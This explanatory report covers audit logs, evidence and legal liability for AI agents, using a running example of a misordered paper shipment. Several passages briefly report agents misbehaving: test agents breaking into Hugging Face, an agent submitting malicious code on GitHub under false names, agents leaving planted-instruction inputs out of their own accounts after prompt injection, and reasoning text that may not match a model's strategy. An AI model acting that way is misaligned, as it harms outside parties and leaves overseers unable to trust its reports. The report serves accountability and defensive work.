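Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be *tamper-evident*, meaning anyone who checks them can detect a later change. They don't prescribe a method, but a common one is a hash chain, in which each record's fingerprint is computed from its content and the previous record's fingerprint.

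Suppose the logistics firm logs three steps of the paper order. This example uses a toy formula for fingerprints: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of cartons and keep the last four digits. The record before these three has the fingerprint 1234.

```
Request received,   400 cartons:  7 × 1234 +   400 =  9,038  →  9038
Order sent,       4,000 cartons:  7 × 9038 + 4,000 = 67,266  →  7266
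Order confirmed,  4,000 cartons:  7 × 7266 + 4,000 = 54,862  →  4862
```

After the complaint, someone at the firm changes the first record to 4,000 cartons to shift the blame to the retailer. The formula now gives 2638 for that record, which doesn't match the stored fingerprint, 9038. If the person replaces 9038 with 2638, the next fingerprint no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Recalculating all three fingerprints gives 2638, 2466 and 1262.

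The toy formula gives 400 and 10,400 cartons the same fingerprint. Real systems instead apply a function such as SHA-256 to the whole record, and finding two different records with the same hash is infeasible in practice.

A hash chain offers little protection if only the firm has a copy, because anyone who can edit the whole log can also recalculate the chain. The edit is detectable only if someone outside the firm knows that the last fingerprint used to be 4862. That knowledge is also needed to detect whether the firm has deleted the last few records, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain.

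### Records that were false or missing from the start

The hash chain would preserve the wrong number if the firm's software logged a request for 4,000 cartons when the retailer had asked for 400, and it would have no gap if the software never logged the request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore want the service that keeps the records to be separate from the agent. They argue that an agent that records itself can't provide non-repudiation to a third party. They also want each tool or service to log the request it received instead of relying on the agent's report. Their Internet-Draft dates from May 2026 and was due to expire in November.

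Several kinds of outside evidence can strengthen a log:

| Method | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | An independent service signs the fingerprint 4862 and the time, which proves that the records existed by then | Records that were already false or missing |
| Transparency log | The firm registers its records in a list that can only grow, so it can't later deny them or give two auditors different versions | Records that were false when registered, and events never registered |
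| Receipt signed by both parties | Each company has the other's signature on the same terms | What happened inside either company, and anything both of them misreport |
| Attestation of the recording system | Evidence of which software made the record, and in what configuration | Mistakes made by the approved software |

An outside timestamp is most useful if the firm gets it before anyone complains. If a service signed the log's fingerprint an hour after the order, the firm would have had to falsify the log by then, a week before the 4,000 cartons arrived.

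Reid and colleagues suggest that both companies' agents issue a structured acknowledgment of the terms before either commits to a deal, similar to a joint receipt. The retailer and the logistics firm would both have acknowledged 400 cartons. The logistics firm and the supplier would both have acknowledged 4,000, so their acknowledgments would match even though the quantity was wrong. Investigators would find the error only by comparing the two exchanges.

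### Joining the companies' logs

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that requests carry a shared trace identifier, which every company stores with its own records so that investigators can compare them. The web already has a standard for passing such identifiers along, but they note that it would need additions for identity, delegation and authorization. Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match orders by product, quantity and time, which is unreliable if the logistics firm bought paper for several customers that morning, especially if the quantity changed along the way.

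Clocks may also disagree. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its request at 11:57:10 by the retailer's clock and gets a signed receipt at 11:57:12. The receipt says the request arrived at 11:56:41 by the logistics firm's clock. The request must have arrived between 11:57:10 and 11:57:12 on the retailer's clock, so the logistics firm's clock is 29 to 31 seconds slow. Investigators can add 30 seconds to the times in the firm's other records from that morning, provided nobody reset the clock between those records and the receipt.

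Companies also keep logs for different lengths of time. The supplier might keep orders for seven years, the logistics firm might keep agent logs for 90 days, and the model vendor might keep text for 30 days. If a dispute starts 40 days after an order, investigators can still establish what the logistics agent ordered, but the vendor no longer has the text the model read. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each organization's security policy. Companies that trade through agents could instead agree to a common minimum period and to keep relevant logs longer once a dispute begins.

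### The paper order with one record missing

Suppose the logistics firm has lost record 81, its copy of the retailer's request. The other records survive, and investigators have converted all the times to the retailer's clock:

| Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 11:56:30 | Retailer | The employee asks for 400 cartons |
| 11:57:10 | Retailer | The purchasing agent requests 400 cartons under trace identifier T-7714 |
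| 11:57:11 | Logistics firm, record 81 | Missing |
| 11:57:12 | Retailer | The logistics firm's signed receipt for T-7714 arrives, with a hash of the request |
| 11:58:02 | Logistics firm, record 82 | The logistics agent looks up the paper and reads "10 reams per carton" |
| 11:58:50 | Logistics firm, record 83 | The logistics agent orders 4,000 cartons under T-7714 |
| 11:58:51 | Supplier | A signed order for 4,000 cartons arrives under T-7714 |

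The supplier's copy of the signed order matches record 83, so the quantity was already 4,000 when the order left the logistics firm. The retailer's log shows a request for 400. But the retailer could have edited its log, and the logistics firm could claim that the missing record was for 4,000.

Investigators hash the retailer's copy of the request, which is for 400 cartons, and get the same value as in the signed receipt. The logistics firm therefore received a request for 400, and the number changed inside the firm during the next 99 seconds. The retailer's log would be weaker evidence without the receipt, though an outside timestamp from the same day would help.

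The hash chain can also help investigators replace the missing record. If record 82 includes the fingerprint of record 81, they can use it to check whether a copy of record 81 found in a backup is genuine.

The reason for the change is less certain. The logistics agent may have converted 400 cartons into 4,000 reams and then ordered 4,000 cartons. But planted text on the product page or an intruder on the server could have produced the same records. Investigators could tell these explanations apart only with the full page and the model's input and output, which the model vendor may still have.

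### Keys and permissions at the time of the act

By the time investigators check the supplier's copy of the signed order two months later, the logistics firm may have replaced its key and removed the old one from its directory. The check would then fail even though the signature was valid on the day. A check can also pass for a signature that was invalid on the day, because a signature still matches its public key after the owner has revoked the key. The supplier should therefore save the public key it used and record where it got the key and when it last checked whether the key was still valid.

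Investigators also need to know when the supplier could have learned of a revocation. Suppose the logistics firm withdrew its key at 11:50, but its directory had marked the supplier's stored copy as valid until 12:30. The order at 11:58 used a withdrawn key, but the supplier was following the directory's instructions in accepting it.

Permissions also change. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for every change, such as a new grant, an extra approval, a narrower limit, a revocation or an expiry. Investigators can follow these records in sequence to find out what the agent was allowed to do at 11:58. This requires accurate clocks, because a 30-second error could make it look as if the employee had canceled the authorization before the order instead of after it.

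### When the agent is known but its principal is not

Investigators may find the agent that made a mistake and still be unable to connect it to an accountable principal. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen within a single organization:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent uses an account that belongs to several principals or to none.
- **Agents with many users.** Nobody records which principal each task is for, as could happen with the logistics agent and its forty customers.
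- **Identities without owners.** The agent has its own name, but the organization hasn't properly linked it to an accountable principal. For example, the employee who set up the agent may have left without a successor.

A tamper-evident log can't fix any of these, because it only preserves what someone recorded. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and linking it to a named owner who oversees the agent's setup and behavior. They also recommend deciding in advance which roles are accountable for an agent system, which would help when several decisions, each reasonable, combine to cause harm.

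### What an agent's own account is worth

If the logistics agent wrote, "Ordered 4,000 cartons as the customer requested," the signed receipt would contradict it. But even an explanation that fits every other record is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

The same caution applies to *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that this text may not match the strategy a model follows. They still regard it as one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, partly because models can't solve some tasks without writing out certain steps. If the logistics agent had written "400 cartons = 4,000 reams", investigators would have a good lead to check against the other records.

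*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models reconstruct an agent's actions from logs, using 64 actions from simulated banking tasks. The researchers had asked the agents to list the inputs behind each action, using labels such as `in-3`. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs and tried to identify which records the agents had cited.

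In 28 of the 64 cases, a reader needed a table that linked the labels to the records. When the researchers withheld this table, the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Both models usually guessed instead:

| Model reading the log | Unsupported claims without the table | Unsupported claims that happened to be right | Supported answers with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 of 28 | 12 | 21 of 28 |
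| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 28 | 22 | 24 of 28 |

A test that scored only accuracy would count the lucky guesses as successes, although nothing in the log supported them. Even with the full table, each model gave an unjustified answer in 15 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors, with or without the table. A company that uses AI to read its logs, as Hugging Face did in July, should therefore have ordinary software check every link it can.

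The test covered 13 tasks in one simulated bank and involved no human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so their results don't measure how often real logs lack them.

Their other experiments suggest that an agent's list of inputs does not reliably show what influenced it. Among 54 runs with planted instructions, they identified four qualifying incidents, all involving the same model and task. In each, the agent's list for its first unauthorized action left out the input that contained the planted text.

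Rerunning the agent without the suspected cause could provide better evidence, but only if the error recurs when the agent is rerun unchanged. Yun and colleagues tried this with one incident. The error didn't recur in two unchanged reruns or in two without the suspected input, so they couldn't tell whether that input had caused it.

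## What does the law need before it holds someone responsible for an agent's act?

A court can often decide who pays for the 4,000 cartons the logistics agent ordered, even if investigators never learn why it ordered them. The court first asks whether the order counts as the act of some person or company, which depends more on who was using the agent than on the agent's reasoning.

### When an automated order is a company's own act

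In the US, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, including an act performed through a program. In the drafters' example, a business programs a computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The computer's purchase order is attributed to the business, just as it would be if an employee had typed it.

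Under Section 14, two programs that deal with each other can form a contract for the businesses that use them, even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* is one state's version of this rule. The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from the way people program and use the machines.

Language models are less predictable than the programs of 1999. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN's commission on international trade law, expressly covers unpredictable systems, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution.

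UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors that help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For the order at the supplier, most of these factors point to the logistics firm. The retailer wanted the paper, but it didn't deploy the logistics agent or control its settings.

*Attribution* here means only linking an action to a person instead of to the machine. It doesn't establish that the message came from the logistics firm, or that the firm has to pay for the result. UNCITRAL leaves the first question to authentication and the second to other law.

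Companies that want more certainty can set their own rules in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute hadn't approved the May 2026 version.

### What a working security procedure proves

If the logistics firm denies that it placed the order, the supplier has to show that it did. UETA allows any kind of evidence, including evidence that a *security procedure*, such as a signature check, worked. The drafters expected such evidence to be useful against a claim that a hacker had intervened. But section 9 doesn't require a court to presume that an order with a valid signature came from the firm.

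A weak procedure still counts as evidence, but a court can give it less weight. An API key shared by a dozen programs does little to rebut a claim that someone stole it, while a signature from a key in the firm's security chip is much stronger evidence. The supplier can also rely on ordinary clues, such as the firm's usual delivery address or their past dealings.

Under EU law, a *qualified electronic seal*, which a company obtains through a supervised provider, creates a legal presumption that the data came from that company and hasn't changed. A signature checked against a key that the logistics firm publishes on its own website doesn't carry that presumption.

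### When the quantity is wrong

In one of UETA's examples, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer changes the number to 1,000. Section 10 has special rules for some errors like this and leaves the rest to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

| How 400 became 4,000 | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy changed the order, and the supplier skipped a check that both companies had agreed to use | Section 10, on agreed security procedures | The firm can cancel if it followed the procedure and the check would have caught the change |
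| A person typed an extra zero into the supplier's automated shop, which gave no chance to correct it | Section 10, on errors by individuals | The person can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods without having benefited from them |
| The logistics agent confused reams with cartons | Ordinary law of mistake | The firm probably has to honor the order, unless the supplier had reason to notice the error |

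The rule for individuals doesn't apply if the buyer had a chance to catch the error, so sellers have a reason to show a confirmation screen. The rule doesn't help a company whose own agent made the mistake.

UNCITRAL's optional article 8 covers unexpected orders placed by a firm's automated system. It starts from the principle that a firm bears the risk of what its system does. The supplier loses the right to rely on the order only if the firm couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

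The supplier's sales records would be important evidence on the second point. If the logistics firm had bought between 300 and 500 cartons a month for two years, the supplier should have phoned to check an order for 4,000. If this was the firm's first order, the supplier had little reason to question it.

The first condition may be harder to meet. Companies know that language models make mistakes, so a court could decide that a firm should expect an occasional wrong quantity. If the logistics agent had already confused reams with cartons in the spring, the firm could hardly call the same error unexpected in December, and the supplier might use the firm's own incident reports as evidence.

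### Who else might have to pay

The supplier or another injured party may have claims against several parties, each on a different ground.

| Party | Possible ground | What the claimant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agent | Contract | The order was the operator's act |
| | Negligence | Careless setup or supervision caused a foreseeable loss |
| Holder of the signing key, such as a platform that signs for its customers' agents | Contract or negligence | The holder broke a promise to protect the key, or was careless with it |
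| Principal | Agency | The principal authorized the order, led the supplier to believe it had, or approved it afterwards |
| Model vendor | Product liability | A defect in the model caused a kind of harm that the law covers |
| | Contract | The vendor broke a promise to its customer |
| Thief, or author of planted text | Fraud or computer misuse | The person acted with the intent that the offense requires |

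In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software doesn't count, so the retailer's legal agent in the paper order is the logistics firm. Because the supplier didn't know about the retailer, the retailer is an *undisclosed principal*. In the US, the logistics firm is then a party to the contract, and the retailer is generally also a party if the firm stayed within its actual authority. If the retailer authorized 400 cartons, the supplier could probably pursue the retailer for those 400 but not for the other 3,600. A delegation chain that contained the 400-carton limit would be good evidence of what the retailer authorized.

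The supplier has weaker claims in negligence and product liability, because many US courts restrict both when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. The supplier would therefore have trouble suing the model vendor over unwanted paper. The logistics firm has a contract with the vendor, but such contracts often limit what a customer can recover. The vendor would face a more serious claim if an agent had, for example, damaged a warehouse by changing its heating controls.

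Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the system didn't cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't create a new claim, so the injured party still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

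### Agents that use a customer's account

The main US dispute so far over agents on other companies' websites is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay out of areas that need a login. Amazon argued that Comet did neither, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish the assistant's activity from a person's.

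Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court in that case held that a platform can withdraw another company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon customers' accounts.

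The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that ban on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Its decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's computer and exchanges data with Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

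Amazon argued that Perplexity should be held responsible for the assistant because Perplexity's servers direct what it does. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. The comparison is weak because the assistant chooses its own steps, and the court accepted that it seems to do more than passively collect data. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so judges interpret unclear wording in the defendant's favor. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals.

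The ruling concerns only a temporary ban, not the final outcome. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, and whether different facts might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant enough to gain access itself. An agent that logs in from its operator's own servers with a customer's password would probably be closer to *Power Ventures*.

Customers might also be held responsible for what the assistant does. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to examine how much software companies do to help their users, with no clear line at which the company becomes responsible.

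Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A software industry group supported the petition and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's acts, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

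The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then revised its complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now alleges Perplexity's own servers contradict something the company told the appeals court. Evidence about those servers could matter a lot, because the August ruling rested on the record at the time.

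### How these rules fit the July 2026 incidents

Perplexity's main argument wouldn't have helped OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's own test, so no outside customer could count as the person who accessed Hugging Face. But the CFAA punishes *intentional* access without authorization. OpenAI intended its agents to look for security flaws in a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests it meant them to attack Hugging Face.

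Negligence doesn't require intent. A claim would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had noticed the test agents misusing an internal server, which would be important evidence of what the company could have foreseen. If California law applied, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense. Hugging Face would still have to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers.

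The same distinction applies to the agent that submitted malicious code on GitHub during the AI Security Institute's test. The false names it used are evidence of deception by the software, but proving a crime of intent would require evidence of a person's state of mind. The decision to give the agents internet access and disable safeguards would be more relevant to whether the institute took enough care.

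### Who pays when a credential is stolen

Banks and their business customers have had a rule for stolen credentials since long before AI agents. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have enacted, covers payment orders such as wire transfers. If a thief sends one, the bank normally has to refund the customer. The loss shifts to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure and these conditions are met:

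- The procedure was *commercially reasonable*. A judge decides this by considering the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use.
- The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, and followed both the procedure and any written limits from the customer.

The customer can still get the money back by proving that the thief wasn't someone it had trusted with its payments and didn't get the necessary access or information from a source the customer controlled. Whether the customer was careless doesn't matter. The origin of a leak is therefore worth investigating even if nobody can identify the thief.

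One requirement is a sound procedure. In March 2010, a thief used stolen login details to send $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a real estate services company in Missouri. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered a system that required a second employee to approve every transfer, but Choice Escrow had declined it twice. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure was commercially reasonable and that the company had to bear the loss.

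In 2012, an appeals court held that a bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable, so the bank couldn't use it to shift the loss from fraudulent transfers to its customer. The customer was Patco, a construction company in Maine. In May 2009, thieves made six transfers totaling about $588,000 from Patco's account, of which the bank recovered about $243,000. The bank had been asking security questions for every transfer over one dollar, which gave malware on a customer's computer frequent chances to record the answers. The bank's software flagged the thieves' transfers as unusually risky, but nobody reviewed the warnings or told Patco.

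A similar rule for agents would give both sides a reason to use better credentials. If the supplier had offered to require a second approval for orders above 1,000 cartons and the logistics firm had refused, the firm would have a weak case after a thief ordered 4,000. If the supplier had accepted a copied API key and ignored its own fraud alert, the supplier would be in a similar position to Patco's bank.

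But Article 4A doesn't apply to orders for paper. Without an agreement on the matter, a thief's order isn't the logistics firm's act under UETA, and the supplier usually bears the loss unless the firm's own conduct makes it responsible. The two companies could agree on a rule like the banks', but a supplier that has never dealt with the firm has no such agreement.

The comparison also fails when a prompt injection misleads an agent. Liability under Article 4A depends partly on whether the customer authorized the order. A thief's order is plainly unauthorized, but a misled agent uses its operator's genuine credential as the operator set it up to do, so a court might well treat the order as the operator's own. The bank's procedure would then not matter, and the operator's best argument would be that the other side should have noticed something wrong.

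### Who has to prove what

In most civil cases, claimants must show that their version is more likely true than not. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The same log could therefore be enough to make the logistics firm pay for an order but not to convict one of its employees of fraud.

| Point in dispute | Who has to prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The order was the logistics firm's act | The supplier | More likely than not |
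| A log is what the party offering it represents it to be | The party offering it | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree |
| The bank followed the agreed procedure | The bank | More likely than not |
| The thief's information didn't come from the customer | The customer | More likely than not |
| A person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | The prosecutor, in a criminal case | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

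### Getting evidence from the other side

The party that has to prove a claim often doesn't have the records to do it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this for people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

The claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

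The court also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules could help someone whose home AI agent deleted their family photos while tidying a disk, because the directive covers the loss of private data. They wouldn't help in the paper dispute, because only human beings can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business.

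Disclosure is useful only if the records exist. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An agent that orders paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its logs depend on contracts and company policy.

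US courts rely on *discovery*, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena outsiders such as a model vendor. A party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve its records. In federal court, if it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable care, the judge can take steps to undo the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the party meant to keep the records from its opponent before telling a jury to assume they were unfavorable to that party.

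### Machine records in a US court

Before a jury considers the supplier's log, the supplier has to *authenticate* it, which in court means showing that the log is what the supplier says it is. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the supplier can do this by describing the system that made the log and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying. Written certification also works for copies of data, which experts usually identify by their hashes.

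A tamper-evident log makes certification easier, but the other side can still dispute what the log means. If the court admits the log, the jury may see it but may still conclude that a thief placed the order.

US courts generally restrict *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The rule covers statements by people, so an automatic entry such as "order received at 11:58:51" usually falls outside it. By the same reasoning, courts could admit an AI agent's written explanation of its own order, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent and the explanation may be wrong.

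Proposed Rule 707 would address part of this problem. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness and that output would be expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

In a trial over the Hugging Face intrusion, the raw log would probably need only ordinary authentication. The timeline that AI agents built from that log is closer to an expert's analysis, so the proposed rule could apply to it. A judge would then have good reason to consider that Yun and colleagues got unjustified answers from models reading complete logs.

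The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. It isn't in force. The Supreme Court must approve a new federal rule of evidence, and Congress then has a period in which to block it. New rules normally take effect on December 1, so this one couldn't apply before December 2027. Until then, judges have to use the existing rules on expert testimony, authentication and unfair prejudice.

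### The paper order in court

Suppose each carton costs $40 and the supplier sues the logistics firm for the full $160,000. The supplier offers the signed order and a certificate for its log as evidence. The firm's record 83 shows the same order, so the firm can't credibly deny placing it. The firm probably has to pay unless an order for 4,000 cartons was so unusual that the supplier should have asked about it.

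The firm then tries to recover the money from the retailer, claiming the retailer asked for 4,000 cartons. The retailer produces its own copy of the request and the firm's signed receipt, so it doesn't need the court to assume anything about the firm's missing record. The retailer owes $16,000 at the supplier's price, and the firm is left with a $144,000 loss and 3,600 cartons to resell or return.

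The firm can lose either dispute even if no one explains the agent's reasoning. In a claim against the model vendor, however, the firm would have to explain that reasoning to show that the model was at fault, rather than the firm's own product data or instructions. It may be unable to do so if the vendor deleted the model's input and output after 30 days.

If a thief used the firm's credential, the supplier might be unable to prove that the order was the firm's act. In that case, the supplier would have to show that the firm had agreed to bear the risk or was legally responsible for the theft. If someone instead planted text on the product page, the order is probably still the firm's, but the firm could sue whoever planted the text if it can find them.

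### Is there no liability framework for AI agents?

Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They point out that the EU AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. They add that the US has no federal law on AI identity and that no technical standard covers the whole delegation process.

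A court can hold a company liable for an agent's act without an identity law. UETA has let US courts treat a program's orders as its user's own for more than two decades, and California no longer lets defendants use an AI's autonomy as a defense. The EU's rules on liability for defective products are in a separate law from the AI Act.

The claim is more convincing if a "framework" means one set of rules that divides a loss among the operator, principal, key holder and model vendor. None of UETA, AB 316 or the Product Liability Directive does this. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. The Ninth Circuit found little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

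The missing rules matter most to companies that have no contract with each other. The logistics firm and the retailer can agree in their contract who pays for a wrong quantity. A stranger whose website an agent damages has to find the operator and then fit the loss into negligence, product liability or computer misuse law.

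## Should agents be required to carry an identity?

Requiring every agent to carry an identity might help strangers find the operator of an agent that harmed them. The requirement could come from a law that forbids unregistered agents, a network that excludes them, or a single shop that turns them away.

### Four answers

Companies that sell identity software mostly want no anonymous agents. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the leading vendors register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organization, and let the operator watch what it does. One of them, Ping Identity, sees identity becoming "the universal language of accountability, for humans and agents alike". Spruce Systems (2026), another identity company, told NIST that all agents performing workloads "must have a unique handle or identifier". NIST also wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to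 the user or system that operates it. These are recommendations about how to run agents, not proposals for a law.

A second view is that identity should stay voluntary and that services should decide what they accept. Web Bot Auth works this way. The pressure to identify an agent then depends on how many services require it, as Amazon's terms already do.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* takes a third position. It separates *association* (binding an agent to a verified person or company) from *disclosure* (revealing who that is). Association would apply to agents whose actions have legal consequences, and only a legal authority following due process could obtain disclosure. The paper argues that a system in which nobody can ever trace an agent provides immunity, and points out that banks no longer offer anonymous accounts.

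Others don't want agents' identities to depend on a large company or a state. astral100 (2026) asked NIST to look beyond enterprise standards to identifiers that suit open networks. A commenter on NIST's post, from the company Hushmesh, argues that an agent inherits every weakness of the organization that runs it, including those of its administrators and key management. When agents from several organizations work together, those weaknesses add up.

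### Split knowledge in China

China's national identity system for agents is the most developed example of the third position. Suppose a self-employed bookbinder in China wants an agent to buy paper. The bookbinder would register it as follows:

1. The bookbinder opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies the bookbinder's identity, partly with a face scan.
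2. The ministry's service sends the center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The center always gets the same number for this person, while any other organization would get a different one.
3. The center issues the bookbinder a digital identifier.
4. The bookbinder installs the center's connector software alongside the agent. The center registers the agent's public key and issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind it.

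The first three steps happen once per person, and the fourth happens for each agent. For companies, the system checks a national register of organizations instead.

When the agent orders paper, it uses its credential to make a new proof for that request. The supplier learns that the agent has a verified principal but not who it is, and keeps the proof as evidence. Each party then has only part of the information:

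| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the bookbinder's legal identity | Any link to the agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the bookbinder's digital identifier, and the agent's key and address | The bookbinder's name |
| China's internet registry, which issues the agent's address | The agent's address and public key | The reference number and the name |
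| Supplier | Proof that this agent made this request | The reference number and the name |

The paper calls this *split-knowledge binding*. If the bookbinder's agent orders 4,000 cartons and nobody pays, the supplier can't find out who is responsible, so it has to persuade a legal authority to act. The authority compels the center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to match the number to a name, and is the only party that sees both records.

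The arrangement protects the bookbinder from a curious supplier and from a thief who breaks into only one of the two agencies, but it protects much less against the state. The paper acknowledges that both agencies belong to the same state and that no technical control would stop them from answering an improper demand. The bookbinder wouldn't be notified. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a whole trace.

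The Ministry of Public Security holds the names and also oversees China's police. Police investigators who want a name might therefore need only the center's half from outside their own ministry. The protection would then depend heavily on whether the center refuses improper requests.

Cryptography could provide a stronger barrier. In a threshold scheme, for example, recovering a name might require any three of five key holders to cooperate. The paper concedes that such a scheme would resist abuse better, but objects that the keys would be hard to manage on a national scale and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

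The center can also see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person, and it can block all of them at once. Only authorized government agencies may request such a block, but the paper does not specify which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

People who built or operate the system wrote the paper, and the first author runs a company that holds shares in the joint venture that operates the system. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no operating data.

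### Identifiers without a central issuer

A *decentralized identifier* (DID) is a name that its holder creates from a public key, without anyone's permission. Anyone who sees the name can look up a document that lists the holder's public keys. This document is often stored on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. The holder proves ownership of the name by signing with the private key.

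The name contains no information about its holder, so other parties issue *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements about the holder. A chamber of commerce could issue the logistics agent a credential showing that its operator is a registered company. The agent would store the credential and present it to the paper supplier, which would check the signature.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, build a design for agents on these two standards. They argue that a central registrar suits agents badly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other and have no registrar in common. Their design, called ABCD, has four parts:

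- an **algorithmic fingerprint**, which ties the identity to a particular model;
- a **behavioral fingerprint**, which compares the agent's performance over time with what that model should produce;
- a **cryptographic identity**, which is the DID;
- a **delegation**, which ties the agent's actions to a human for a limited time.

The first two parts address a gap in workload identity, since a SPIFFE name can stay the same when the operator replaces the model. The ABCD design is meant to detect that change from the agent's behavior.

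The supplier still has to trust several parties. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create valid DIDs at negligible cost, so a thousand DIDs could belong to a thousand businesses or to one person with a script. The supplier can tell these apart only through credentials, which are only as reliable as the checks their issuers made. It also relies on the registry to show which credentials are still valid.

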